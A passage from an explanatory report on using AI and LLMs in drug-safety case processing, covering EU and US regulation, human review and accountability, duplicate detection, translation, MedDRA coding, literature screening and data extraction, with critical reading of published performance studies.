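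The amendments do not mention AI, so companies have to work out when a software supplier counts as a contractor. A vendor that receives the nurse's email and returns a finished case is clearly performing a pharmacovigilance task. If the company runs licensed software on its own computers, the company is performing the task and the supplier only supplies a tool.

The difficult case lies between these arrangements. For example, an intake vendor might send each email to an LLM hosted by a separate AI developer. If extracting the data counts as part of the task, the vendor has arguably subcontracted that work, and the AI developer would have to accept inspections by medicines regulators. If it doesn't count, the contract rules don't cover a step that determines what enters the safety record. Without waiting for a regulator to resolve this, a cautious company could require the vendor to disclose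 which model it uses, give notice before changing it and keep logs that an inspector can read.

### What regulators have published on AI

EMA's 2024 reflection paper on AI in the medicinal product lifecycle is fairly permissive about pharmacovigilance, and allows for models that keep learning while they classify reports and score their severity. The company remains responsible for validating the models, monitoring and documenting their performance, and including them in its pharmacovigilance system. The paper sets out EMA's thinking and creates no new legal duties.

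Under the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, a company rates a model's risk with the model-risk matrix, then plans and carries out tests, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for its purpose. Even a final version would not be binding, because FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking and companies may use another approach that satisfies the law.

In January 2026 EMA and the FDA jointly published ten principles of good AI practice for medicines, covering work from early research to safety monitoring. They include human-centred design, a clear definition of what the AI is for and testing in proportion to risk. The principles give two regulators with different laws a common vocabulary, but they are too general to settle whether a person must read the nurse's email.

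The CIOMS report has even less formal standing. CIOMS states that the views in it are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent those of their institutions. An inspector might well find its advice persuasive, but could not cite a company for not following it.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 is binding law, and its strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU product safety laws, including those on medical devices but not those on medicines. A system can also be high-risk if its use is on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and the emergency triage of patients.

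Processing safety reports for a drug company is not on the list, so ordinary pharmacovigilance software is not high-risk. A tool that helped a doctor diagnose a drug reaction in a patient might be, if it counted as a medical device. Monitoring and evaluating employees' performance is on the list, so an AI system that graded the company's human reviewers could also be high-risk, even though the system whose work they review is not.

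As adopted, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its requirements on the listed uses, with those for AI in regulated products following a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Neither timetable affects software outside the high-risk class. A separate transparency rule, originally due to apply from August 2026, is more relevant to case follow-up. If a chatbot asks the nurse for missing details, it must generally be designed to inform her that she is dealing with an AI.

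Even for high-risk systems, the Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Remote biometric identification is an exception, because two competent people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it. This exception shows that EU lawmakers can require human confirmation of every result, but they have not done so in pharmacovigilance.

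### A stricter approach in manufacturing

Drug manufacturing may soon have much tighter limits on AI. Draft Annex 22 would add a chapter on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari reports that it was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026. It had drawn about 1,300 comments, and EMA had said in February that it expected a final document by the end of the year.

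The draft covers critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that stay fixed and always give the same output for the same input, so generative AI "should not be used" for critical uses. In less critical work, a company may use generative AI if qualified people take responsibility for checking that its output suits the purpose.

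Annex 22 would not apply to pharmacovigilance. If its definition of critical uses did apply, many uses of LLMs at intake would probably count as critical, because a made-up start date damages the integrity of the safety data. EMA's reflection paper, by contrast, is open to models that keep changing. There is a reasonable argument for treating manufacturing and pharmacovigilance differently. A defective batch goes straight to patients, whereas one wrong entry in a case report is a small part of the evidence about a drug, and staff may still correct it. The argument is weaker when a filter discards an email, since nobody will look at the record later.

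The draft is more useful on human review. It is clearer than most of the texts on pharmacovigilance that human review is a control whose performance needs evidence. A company may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it must monitor that person's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Depending on the stakes and the amount of testing, it may have to review every output. The draft also requires the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, a standard close to Ball and Dal Pan's.

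| Text | Legal force | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive and implementing regulations | Binding | Qualified staff and a named person in charge; no express duty to read each case |
| US reporting rules | Binding | Medical judgement for some events; reviewer not specified |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Detailed oversight duties only for high-risk systems |
| EMA's Module VI | Guidance | Data entry checked in full or by random sample |
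| ICH guideline on case reports | Guidance | A medical reviewer considers diagnosis and cause |
| EMA and FDA papers on AI | Non-binding | Controls in proportion to risk |
| CIOMS report | Expert consensus | Some human oversight as a rule, in proportion to risk |
| Draft Annex 22 | Draft for manufacturing | Possibly every output, depending on risk and testing |

### Does accountability require someone to review each case?

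Even if no rule requires a person to read every case, such a duty might follow from the company's responsibility for the outcome. The argument would go like this:

1. The law makes the company responsible for how it handles each report.
2. The company cannot transfer that responsibility to software or to a vendor.
3. It must therefore be able to explain any decision about a case and correct it if it is wrong.
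4. Only a person who reviewed the case at the time can explain or correct the decision.
5. So a person must review every case.

The company's responsibility is well established in both EU and US law, and the EU rules on subcontracting don't allow the company to transfer it to a vendor. Software cannot take it on either, since a program can't hold a marketing authorisation or pay a fine. The EU's rules on verifiable data, traceability and updates also provide good support for the need to explain and correct decisions. In the United States, companies must keep raw data and correspondence about adverse events for ten years, which serves much the same purpose.

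The fourth step of the argument is wrong, at least for decisions that people can check against a source. Suppose an inspector asks in 2029 why the company rated the jaundice case as serious. An employee who has never seen the case can open the saved email, see that the patient spent two nights in hospital and confirm the rating. If the rating was wrong, she can submit a correction. The person who approved the record three years earlier would also have to check the email, because she would hardly remember the case.

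But inspectors will never ask about most cases, and a company can't correct an error that nobody notices. This is the best reason for wanting a person to look at each record, although it assumes that the person would notice the error. Bhandari describes a manufacturer whose AI tool rated the risk of production incidents. The quality team approved every rating, and each one looked plausible. He and the client saw that one site never received a high rating only when they compared several months of results by site. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and looked for words such as "sterile", but this site did packaging, and some of its incidents should have been rated high.

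That is one consultant's account of one client, but the problem could easily arise in pharmacovigilance. If a model trained on hospital reports underrated the seriousness of cases that patients describe in their own words, each rating might look reasonable to the employee who approved it. A monthly comparison of ratings by type of reporter would be more likely to reveal the fault. Bhandari's client responded by requiring a formal assessment before anyone used the tool at a site it had not been trained on.

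Decisions that rest on judgement are different. In 2029 a clinician could read the jaundice case and form a new opinion about whether drug X was the cause, but that would not explain why the company reached its conclusion in 2026. A rationale that an LLM wrote at the time would not be enough either, because it may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer. If the conclusion decided whether a report went to the regulator, the company should be able to give reasons that a competent person accepted before the decision took effect. Accountability therefore seems to require individual review in these cases, even though the legislation does not expressly demand it.

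A company can reduce the number of such decisions by settling some of them in advance. Its doctors could draw up a list of conditions that always count as serious, or the company could submit every serious report from a patient support programme unless a clinician has ruled out a causal link. The software would then apply a judgement that people had already made and could defend. The drawback is more reports of little value, which regulators also have to process. The jaundice case can't be settled with a list, because a clinician has to decide how strongly to suspect the antibiotic.

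## Duplicate detection, translation and coding

Automation has gone furthest in the routine tasks of finding duplicate reports, translating reports into English and coding events in MedDRA. Tasks with better results do not necessarily get less human checking. At least one large regulator runs duplicate detection on every report it receives, and nobody confirms most of the software's decisions. People still check every translation, even though the published results for translation look better.

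### Why one patient becomes several reports

The woman with jaundice could easily enter the FDA's database four times. The nurse writes to the company that sells drug X, and the hospital doctor writes to the FDA. The antibiotic is also a suspect drug, so its maker may submit its own report. If the doctor publishes the case, other companies may find the article and report the case again. Companies that monitor EudraVigilance may also find one another's reports there and send them to the FDA, which may already have them.

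*An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,297 reports from 12 FDA safety reviews to see how duplicate reports differ. Reviewers judged 901 (39%) to be duplicates, in 237 sets of up to 21 reports. The sample was not random, and the rate in the whole database is probably lower.

A rule requiring identical entries would have missed most of these sets, because the reports agreed on all seven coded items compared in only 16% of them. Sex matched in 94% of sets and age in 89%, but the list of suspect products matched in 70% and the coded adverse events in 29%.

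A permanent case number would be a simpler solution. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the recommended practices, provided that nobody changes the number when passing the report on. But in a January 2023 copy of VigiBase with about 36 million reports, Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues could link only about 65,000 pairs by their numbers (*A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, 2026). A preliminary check suggested that about a quarter of such links were wrong.

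### How the software finds duplicates

CIOMS describes a system that a regulator and an academic partner built over several years. It does not name the regulator, but the details match the FDA tool in a US health department inventory, HHS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*. The system works in four steps:

1. It filters the pairs. Thirty million reports form about 450 trillion pairs, so the system first discards those that fail minimum requirements for similarity, such as similar demographic data.
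2. It scores each remaining pair for similarity, using both the coded fields and the narratives.
3. It joins pairs that score above a tested threshold into networks, then splits these into tightly linked groups. Without the split, one weak link could merge two separate cases.
4. It picks the most representative report in each group as the reference case. It flags the others as duplicates and leaves them out of the statistical search for signals.

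The scoring in the second step is probabilistic, and it gives more weight to rare matches than to common ones. If a fraction *p* of all reports contain some value, two unrelated reports both contain it with probability *p*², while two reports of the same case both contain it with probability close to *p*. The match is therefore about 1/*p* times as likely if the reports describe the same case. With invented frequencies, the scoring for the nurse's and the doctor's reports might look like this:

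| Both reports give | Share of all reports | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 60% | 1.67 |
| Age 67 | 1 in 60 | 60 |
| Drug X | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Jaundice | 1 in 300 | 300 |

The product of the factors is about 300 million. (The software adds their logarithms, which is equivalent.) Suppose one of 30 million other reports duplicates the nurse's. The odds that it is this one are then 300 million to 30 million, or 10 to 1. If the drug were paracetamol and appeared in one report in 50, the same matches would give odds of only 1 to 20.

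Mismatches lower the score, and missing information leaves it unchanged. In the VigiBase method that Barrett and colleagues describe, a mismatch in adverse events lowers the score less than a mismatch in drugs, because two people often code the same event differently.

The multiplication assumes that the items are independent, which they may not be. If drug X harms the liver and one in ten of its reports mentions jaundice, a match on jaundice multiplies the odds by 10 instead of 300, and the final odds are 1 to 3 instead of 10 to 1. The VigiBase method corrects for such correlations. Without the correction, software would be most likely to merge reports from separate patients when a drug has a characteristic side effect, and each separate case is evidence of that effect.

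### How well it works

According to CIOMS, the algorithm found 77% of the known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports in an early study, with 95% precision, but only 13% among reports on biologics, with 100% precision.

The developers then refined the algorithm, and CIOMS reports an F1 score above 0.9 "in some cases". In the FDA's six-month trial with its own reviewers in 2020 and 2021, however, recall averaged 71% and precision 67% across the sets of reports they labelled. The team later built the present system and tested it on 2,300 reviewer-labelled reports. It outperformed the agency's existing methods, though CIOMS does not give the scores. By 30 July 2025, the system had screened more than 30 million past reports and was processing about 8,000 new ones a day.

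CIOMS says people cannot review and confirm the output at that volume. Reviewers can correct the groups only when they study a case series, a set of reports about one drug and one problem. CIOMS acknowledges that "a solid QA plan is not yet in place", although the agency intends to carry out periodic audits. Nobody had yet studied how removing the flagged reports affects the statistical search for signals, which is one of the system's main purposes.

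The newest results come from VigiBase, where Barrett and colleagues tested a successor to the duplicate detection method used there for more than a decade. They gave each method random pairs of reports until it had flagged 100 pairs, and a doctor then examined the flagged pairs.

| Method | Precision | Recall across test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, drugs | 41% | 24–53% |
| New method, drugs | 54% | 40–86% |
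| New method, vaccines | 92% | 80–85% |

The new method is clearly better, but a precision of 54% is low for software whose decisions mostly go unreviewed. The figure somewhat understates the method's performance, because many of the wrong pairs were related in some other way and sampling by pairs gives large groups heavy weight (21 duplicates form 210 pairs). It is also uncertain which pairs are true duplicates. VigiBase holds anonymised reports with less detail than national databases, and a second annotator's labels agreed with the doctor's only moderately to substantially. Wu and colleagues class duplicate detection as well defined, with clear tolerances for error, but pairs with little information can take as much judgement as parts of medical assessment.

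The averages also did not show that the older method failed seriously in two African countries. In one, removing the method's suspected duplicates would have cut the number of reports from 19,042 to 13,363. The doctor examined 15 of the flagged pairs, and none was a duplicate. None of the 15 pairs from the other country was a duplicate either.

The older method measured rarity worldwide, so if a public health programme gave thousands of people a drug that is rare elsewhere, every pair of their reports got a high score for sharing it. The new method uses each country's own frequencies. It would remove only 286 reports in the first country, but 9 of the 15 flagged pairs the doctor checked there were still false matches.

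### What an error does to a signal

Suppose a regulator's screen lists any drug-event combination with at least three reports. Real screens also compare the count with the number expected, but a simple threshold is enough to show the effect of each error.

| Error | Patients with jaundice on drug X | Reports received | Reports counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed duplicate | 2 | 3 | 3 | False signal |
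| Wrong merger | 3 | 3 | 2 | Real signal missed |

In the first row, the nurse and the doctor have both reported the same woman's case, and the software has not linked their reports. In the second row, two women in their sixties had jaundice in the same week, and the software has treated them as the same patient.

A false signal caused by a missed duplicate usually wastes some time before a reviewer reads the three narratives for drug X and notices that two describe the same patient. After a wrong merger, the screen doesn't list the drug, so nobody opens the reports. CIOMS records the agency's view that human control "eliminates any risks" in case series, which is too strong. Reviewers can still overlook a wrong group in a series and, more importantly, they don't check cases that never reach one. Missed duplicates can also hide signals, because extra reports about other drugs raise the background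 rate that drug X is compared with.

Merging reports can lose information even when they really are duplicates. For example, if a nurse and a doctor report the same case but only the nurse mentions an antibiotic, that detail can be lost when the doctor's report becomes the reference case. Janiczak and colleagues say that one duplicate sometimes contains critical information that another lacks, and they knew of no published research on which report to keep. FDA reviewers who assemble a case series by hand combine the details from all the duplicates.

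### Translation, with every output checked

CIOMS's report describes the translation system of a contractor that receives cases for a drug company in 16 languages from 32 countries. Translation took about half the effort of processing foreign-language reports. In 2021 the contractor introduced a tool, based on commercially available technology, that drafts an English version. A human translator compares the draft with the original and corrects the draft. The system retrains the model on those corrections at regular intervals.

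The pilot, in Portuguese, reduced translation effort by about 30%, or about 15% of total effort if translation was half of the work. The company and its contractor then added Chinese, Dutch, French, German and Spanish. By the time of the 2025 CIOMS report, fewer than 10% of outputs needed any correction. The translators still checked every output, and the company separately checked a sample of finished cases. The team was considering checking only samples of the translations, with sample sizes set by language.

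The team also tracks quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how closely a machine's wording matches reference translations. The tool reached 0.6 within six months, which CIOMS equates with the quality of a human translator. That comparison is generous because BLEU does not measure medical accuracy. A translation that dropped "not" from "The jaundice did not resolve after she stopped drug X" would still match nearly all the reference wording, but it would point to the opposite conclusion about the drug.

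The correction rate is more informative, but it counts a changed comma the same as a restored "not", and it includes only the errors that translators noticed. Before reducing checks, the company would need to know how many corrections altered a drug, a date, an outcome or a negation. The results are also for a tool that predates the spread of LLMs. CIOMS mentions projects that use generative AI to translate, extract and summarise on a single platform, but gives no results for them.

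### Removing personal data

The contractor redacts information that could identify the patient before the text goes to the translation tool. Only the local team that received the report keeps the original, so that team can still ask the nurse further questions.

Redaction can expose the patient if it misses a name, or damage the medical content if it removes too much. For example, a program that deletes surnames might delete "Gilbert's" from "Gilbert's syndrome", a common and harmless condition that can itself cause jaundice. A translator who sees only the redacted text could not restore the word, so someone with access to the original has to check the redaction.

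Removing personal details makes duplicates harder to find. The older VigiBase method compared patients' initials, but VigiBase no longer contains them. Some pairs of reports that national regulators know to be duplicates look inconclusive even to an expert working from the VigiBase data.

### Coding in MedDRA

MedDRA has five levels. Lowest level terms are the most specific and include everyday expressions. Each belongs to a preferred term, the level at which safety staff usually count events. Preferred terms are grouped into high level terms, then high level group terms, and finally broad classes that mostly correspond to organ systems.

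A coding program usually searches the dictionary for a short list of candidates, then selects one. An LLM that has to recall a code without such a list may give one that is wrong or does not exist.

*Unlocking Historical Clinical Trial Data with ALIGN* (Seedat, Tozzi and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at AstraZeneca and the University of Cambridge, describes a more elaborate system. It collects candidate codes by similarity of meaning, by keywords and by asking an LLM for suggestions. The LLM then removes candidates that do not fit the official description and answers a multiple-choice question that includes "none of the above". If it spreads its probability over several options, the system can pass the term to a person.

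With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, ALIGN assigned the right high level term to 87% of medical history entries from rheumatoid arthritis trials and 90% from lupus trials. The same model without a candidate list was right for 56% and 53%. A plain search followed by selection did about as well as ALIGN, so most of the improvement came from giving the model a list.

These scores probably overstate how well the system would code a nurse's email. The entries were already the names of preferred terms, so human coders had done the hardest part, and the high level term is less specific than the code a case report needs. In a separate test on drug names, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points to about 90% when the system deferred uncertain names, 30% of the total, to people, which is a lot of human work for a result that still contains errors.

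A test from October 2026 used text closer to ordinary language. In *AskGLP1*, Xue, Somani and colleagues (2026) coded Reddit posts and WebMD reviews about drugs such as semaglutide, which people take for diabetes and weight loss. A search program retrieved the ten closest lowest level terms, and GPT-6 Luna chose one or none. Annotators choosing from the same ten candidates agreed with the model on 96 of 100 side effects and 89 of 100 reasons for taking the drug.

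However, those figures measure only how accurately the model selects a term from the list. When Xue and colleagues also counted cases in which the right term was missing from the list, accuracy for the reasons fell from 89% to 81%. A human checker who sees only the list can't select a missing term either, so checkers need to be able to search the whole dictionary. Companies should also measure how often the right term is missing.

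Coding is also hard to score because several terms can be acceptable. If a patient writes that her eyes have gone yellow, one coder might choose "Jaundice" and another "Ocular icterus", the medical term for yellow eyes. Seedat and colleagues used the code people had assigned most often as the reference answer, so a less common but defensible choice would count as an error. The low agreement on adverse events in the FDA's duplicate sets is partly due to such choices and partly due to some reports in a set mentioning symptoms that others omit.

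Coding consistently can matter as much as picking the best term. Suppose four patients report yellow eyes, and the tool codes two reports under one term and two under another. Neither term reaches a threshold of three reports, even though no individual code is wrong. Checking records one at a time would not reveal this, so the company would have to compare how the tool codes similar phrases, or group related terms before counting reports.

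### Why the better-measured task gets more checking

Duplicate detection runs mostly unchecked, partly because there are too many pairs of reports for people to compare. A day's 8,000 new reports form about 240 billion pairs with 30 million old ones. The VigiBase software compares about a billion pairs a second, so it could get through them in about four minutes. This volume is a reason not to check every decision, but it doesn't explain why there is no plan for checking samples.

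How people did each task before automation probably matters too. The contractor already employed translators, so people were already reading every text when the tool was introduced. Nobody had compared every report in the FDA's database by hand. Janiczak and colleagues argue that for statistical screening, removing duplicates imperfectly is likely to be better than not trying. That is a reasonable standard if the mistakes are scattered, but in the two African countries the older method would have removed a fifth to a third of the reports, apparently almost all wrongly.

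There are also good reasons to be stricter about translation. Everyone who later handles the case relies on the English text, and a reviewer who can't read Portuguese can't notice a missing "not". The company may also have to send the case to a regulator within 15 days. A duplicate flag is easier to undo because the original reports remain available. HHS classes the FDA tool as affecting neither rights nor safety, presumably because it supports internal analysis. That classification seems too lenient for software that helps determine which reports count towards a signal.

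On the published evidence, duplicate detection needs more human checking than it gets. The doctor who examined the African reports found a fault hidden by the global averages after checking only 15 pairs per country, so even small audits by country would be useful. The FDA could also run its screens twice, with and without the flagged reports, and have people read the groups of reports behind any drug-event pair that drops off the list. They would then focus on mergers that could hide a signal.

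Reviewers could probably check only a sample of translations in languages that have needed few serious corrections over a long period. If the company limited full checks to serious cases, the local team would have to identify those cases from the original text, not the English translation. In the jaundice case, if the tool mistranslated the Portuguese sentence about the hospital stay, the case would look non-serious in English and would not get a full check.

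## Finding reports and extracting case data at intake

Someone has to recognise a report before anyone can translate it, code it or check it for duplicates. This is easy with the nurse's email but harder with a scanned hospital letter or a journal article, and many of the articles companies search contain no case. LLMs can now sort these texts and fill in most of the case record. They do well in published tests, but most of those tests are small. The errors with the worst consequences are omissions, such as missing a case entirely or leaving a hospital stay out of the record.

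### Reports that never become cases

If a program wrongly discards the nurse's email, no later check on the database will find it. The company might still hear about the woman from the hospital doctor or find her case in EudraVigilance. Duplicate reports cause trouble later, but here they are a useful backup, except for patients whom only one person reported.

Sampling the discarded texts is better for estimating how often the filter misses reports than for finding the missed reports. Suppose a filter discards 800 emails, five of which describe adverse events. If staff read 100 of the 800 at random, they have a 49% chance of finding at least one of the five. For a 95% chance, they would have to read 360. Small samples pooled over a year can give a good estimate of the miss rate, but the company also needs targeted searches, like the earlier one for drug X and liver symptoms, to recover individual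 cases.

### Screening the medical literature

If the hospital doctor publishes the jaundice case, the companies that sell the two suspect drugs may need to find the article. Typically, a database search produces a list of articles, and people read the abstracts to see which are relevant.

FDA scientists were early to test whether LLMs could do some of this reading. In *Assessing the performance of large language models in literature screening for pharmacovigilance*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-3.5 a few worked examples and asked it which of 200 abstracts were relevant to the safety of chlorine. Its recall was 97% and its specificity was 67%, meaning it missed about one of the 40 relevant abstracts and wrongly flagged about 53 of the 160 irrelevant ones.

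A model with so many false alarms can still save staff a lot of reading. If 20 of 1,000 articles were relevant, the same rates would leave them about 340 to read, including 19 or 20 relevant ones. The test only roughly indicates how well the model would find cases, though, because an article can be about a drug's safety without describing an identifiable patient.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but two of the study's findings are still useful for planning tests of newer models. First, small changes in wording had large effects. When the team replaced "toxicity" with "safety" in one prompt and removed the word "gas", GPT-4's recall rose from 60% to 80% and its specificity fell from 85% to 70%. Second, the prompt that worked best for GPT-3.5, with 97.5% recall, reached only 90% with GPT-4, the more advanced model. A company that upgrades its model therefore has to test its old prompt again.

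The team also ran the model ten times with different sets of examples. It got certain abstracts wrong every time, so taking a majority vote across runs would not have corrected those errors.

A test from the drug company GSK, published in August 2026, is closer to the real task. In *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, Glaser, Raghu and colleagues gave a commercial LLM 89 abstracts that a literature specialist had already assessed. The model correctly identified all 25 that contained a reportable adverse event and flagged none of the others. It also made no mistakes in identifying pregnancy information or full-text articles with a potential safety signal. The batch took 30 minutes, compared with an estimated 890 minutes for manual review.

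This is an excellent result, but 25 events are too few to show that misses are rare. A system that missed one event in nine would still find all 25 about one time in twenty. The specialist's assessment also served as the answer key, so any event that both the specialist and the model overlooked would go unnoticed. The model looked for reportable events only in the abstracts, so even a correct answer about the abstract would lose the jaundice case if it appeared only in a table of the full article. In another part of the same test, tables caused the errors in five of the 89 full-text summaries.

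GSK's team hopes that such tools will eventually make it unnecessary for people to review all of the literature. The company could support this with a larger test in which two specialists read the same articles independently and a third settles their disagreements. That would show how many events each specialist and the model miss.

*Human-in-the-Loop AI-Assisted Full Text Review for Safety Evidence Identification*, presented by Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues at a conference in November 2026, reported 98.8% recall and 98.2% specificity on about 500 publications about five drugs, the highest figures from a larger set of articles. The researchers work for Evidence Prime, which makes the tool they tested. The tool answered screening questions about each publication, highlighted the supporting passages and suggested a decision, which an experienced reviewer then accepted or rejected. The figures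 are less informative than they look because the reference standard was the reviewer's own decisions, made after seeing the tool's suggestions.

The figures therefore measure how often the reviewer agreed with a suggestion she had already seen. If the tool missed an event and she accepted its answer, the miss counted as a success. The reported accuracy, 97.9%, is also lower than both the recall and the specificity, which is impossible if all three come from the same pooled decisions. The team may have averaged the results for the five drugs. The study shows that reviewers can work with the tool and rarely reject its suggestions, but to find out how many events the tool misses, a reviewer would have to read the articles without seeing its suggestions.

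Few other tests exist. Kim and colleagues found only four studies of literature screening and document retrieval among the 83 in their review.

### One article, several cases

After finding a relevant article, the company still has to identify each valid case in it, because one article can contain several. If a doctor describes five identifiable patients who developed jaundice on drug X, the company has five cases to process.

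Evidence Prime also tested part of this task in *From Text to Signal*, a May 2026 poster by Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues. The team used LLM agents (models that each carry out one step of a process) to extract the suspect drugs from 50 publications, with an F1 score of 80%. Of the failures, 82% occurred in articles about several patients, where the agents did not capture every pair of patient and drug. If they found only three of the five jaundice patients, the article would count as processed and two cases would be missing. A reviewer who checked the three records against the article might find every field correct and not notice the missing cases.

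The agents also recorded drugs taken together, such as the cancer medicines ipilimumab and nivolumab, as a single entry. A rule that splits every combined name would wrongly split amoxicillin-clavulanate in the jaundice case, because it is one product. Checking names against a drug dictionary would probably prevent most errors of both kinds.

A third kind of failure is more worrying for ordinary reports. The agents sometimes left out a suspect drug when the article only implied that it caused the reaction. The nurse never writes that drug X caused the jaundice, and the ICH guideline doesn't require her to. A model that requires an explicit causal statement would find no suspect drug in her email and could reject the case as invalid. The model's instructions should say that a reporter doesn't have to state that the drug caused the reaction, and the company's tests should include many reports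 that don't state it.

### How an extraction pipeline works

Once a company has a valid case, staff have to extract the data from the text into fields. CIOMS describes one drug company's test of GPT-4, a 2023 model, for this task. Earlier programs that picked out names and terms of predefined types had not consistently improved intake under real conditions, partly because the information ranges from simple demographics to complex laboratory values.

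The company's pipeline has three steps before a person sees the result. It first converts the documents to a uniform format and removes information that identifies people. GPT-4 then receives the text with a template listing the fields to fill in and hints about where to find each one in the document. Finally, for fields with a fixed list of permitted values, a program matches the answers to that list.

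For the nurse's email, the template might have fields for the patient's sex, each medicine with its start and stop dates, the event, the outcome and any hospital stay. GPT-4 might return "woman", "jaundice", "recovered" and "two nights". The matching program would change "woman" to "Female" and pass "jaundice" on for coding. The email gives no start date for drug X, so the right answer is "not stated". The template has to offer that option explicitly because the model may otherwise guess.

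The reviewer sees the completed fields and a redacted copy of the source, with key terms highlighted and linked to the fields, so a wrong value is easy to spot. If the record gives the woman's age as 76, the reviewer can follow the link and see "67" in the source.

The links are much less helpful for omissions. If the model overlooks the hospital stay, the reviewer has no link to follow. To find it, she has to read the unmarked text, which the design encourages her to skip. A company could counter this by also highlighting words that often matter but that the extraction did not use, such as "ward", "admitted", "nights" and any drug name listed in a dictionary.

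### What the GPT-4 trial found

The company compared the output with the correct values and calculated a match score for each field, averaged over cases of the same type.

| Source | Match scores |
|---|---|
| Clinical studies | 85–100% |
| Patient support programmes | 60–100% |
| Literature | 67–100%, from too few cases for statistical analysis |

It then had four experienced professionals process representative cases. The company randomly assigned them to fill in the fields by hand or to start from fields that GPT-4 had already filled in, and timed their work on each document. Starting from pre-filled fields saved an estimated 39% of the time, or about 20 minutes per case. This implies that a case took about 51 minutes by hand and 31 minutes with the model, so most of the human working time remained.

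On average, GPT-4 extracted 69.4 data points per case, and reviewers corrected 2.4 of them, or 3.5%. The error rate per field is low, but each case has many fields. If errors were spread at random, a company that stopped checking would submit at least one error in about 91% of cases, although many of the errors would be minor.

The correction rate also counts only the errors that reviewers noticed. If they caught three quarters of them, for example, the true average would be 3.2 errors per case, and 0.8 would remain in the finished record. The match scores raise some concern because the worst field for patient support programmes was right only 60% of the time. Missed errors may not explain the gap between that score and the correction rate, though. The weak fields may be rare, the timed cases may have been easier, or reviewers may have accepted different but equally good wording. CIOMS does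 not report how many errors remained in the finished records under either method, so readers cannot tell whether the assisted records were better or worse than those filled in by hand.

The same gap affects the time saving. Part of the 39% presumably comes from less typing, which is a real gain, but part could come from reading the source less carefully. With only four people, the saving could also reflect some of them working faster than others.

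*How LLMs Can Advance Safety Case Intake* (Roemming, Hauben and colleagues, 2025) calls the work a proof of concept and bases its estimate of the efficiency gain partly on other published studies. The governance table in the CIOMS report covers only the specification and development stages and marks routine use as not applicable. In the design, humans fully check every extraction. The trial is therefore good evidence that pre-filled fields can save time for experienced staff, but it offers little support for accepting GPT-4's records without review. Newer models would probably make fewer errors, but the company would still need a better way to count errors.

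### A small trained model against an LLM

Extraction can use a small trained model instead of an LLM. BioBERT, the small model in the FDA pilot, was trained on 80% of about 800 reports in which people had marked the safety concepts. Wu and colleagues compared it with Llama 4 on the remaining 160 or so reports, and again on an existing set of vaccine reports.

| Reports | BioBERT (F1) | Llama 4 (F1) |
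|---|---|---|
| FDA drug reports | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Vaccine reports | 0.53 | 0.31 |

BioBERT produced more exact matches and fewer spurious findings than Llama 4. Llama 4 confused categories more often, marked phrases with the wrong start or end, and made up text positions for phrases.

The comparison is narrow because BioBERT had learned from about 640 annotated drug reports, while Llama 4 was given only written instructions. The annotators followed conventions about what to mark and where each phrase should start and end, which a model can hardly guess without examples. If they marked "severe jaundice" and Llama 4 returned "jaundice", strict scoring would record both a missed phrase and a false alarm, even though a safety reviewer would learn nearly the same thing from either phrase.

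Some of Llama 4's errors also look avoidable. LLMs are bad at counting characters, so the model could instead quote the phrase and let an ordinary program find where it occurs in the text. If the program can't find the quotation, the company has caught a possible hallucination.

Kim and colleagues found that LLMs given no examples usually do worse than models trained for the task, but that asking an LLM to find and correct its own errors closes much of the gap. In one study they reviewed, Zhang and colleagues used this method with GPT-4 to find adverse reactions in text and reached an F1 score of 0.92, higher than the versions of Llama and DeepSeek they had trained for the task. In another, Cheligeer and colleagues used small open models to search hospital records for a single event, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), and found between 87.5% and 100% of cases with few false alarms.

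These scores can't be compared directly with the FDA's because the texts, targets and scoring rules differed, but they do show that 0.42 is not a limit on what LLMs can do at extraction. Still, the FDA pilot suggests that a company with thousands of its own annotated cases may get steadier results from a small model, which is cheaper to run on every report and can stay on the company's own computers. Wu and colleagues suggest using LLMs to draft the annotations that such a model learns from. People would have to correct these drafts carefully, or the small model would learn the LLM's mistakes.

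### When a serious case looks non-serious

Suppose the nurse's email says only that the woman developed jaundice and recovered, and that details are in the attached discharge letter, which is a scan. If the pre-processing step fails to read the letter, the information about her two nights in hospital won't reach GPT-4 and will be missing from the record. The record will still look complete, with a patient, a reporter, two medicines, an event and an outcome. But nothing in it will meet a criterion for seriousness, so the case will probably miss its 15-day deadline.

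The company can prevent this error with a rule that sends a case to a person whenever software could not read an attachment. A better LLM would not prevent it, because the information is lost before the model gets the text. The company should also record "no hospital stay" separately from "not stated", and never treat "not stated" as evidence that a case is non-serious.

A model can also misjudge seriousness even when the report contains all the necessary information. CIOMS describes an unpublished example from practice in which an AI triage system missed some serious cases. Safety experts used LIME, a method that shows which words in a text influenced a model's prediction, and found that the system was relying on the name of the drug. The missed cases all involved over-the-counter medicines. The system had apparently learned that such medicines rarely cause serious events and had applied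 this to individual patients.

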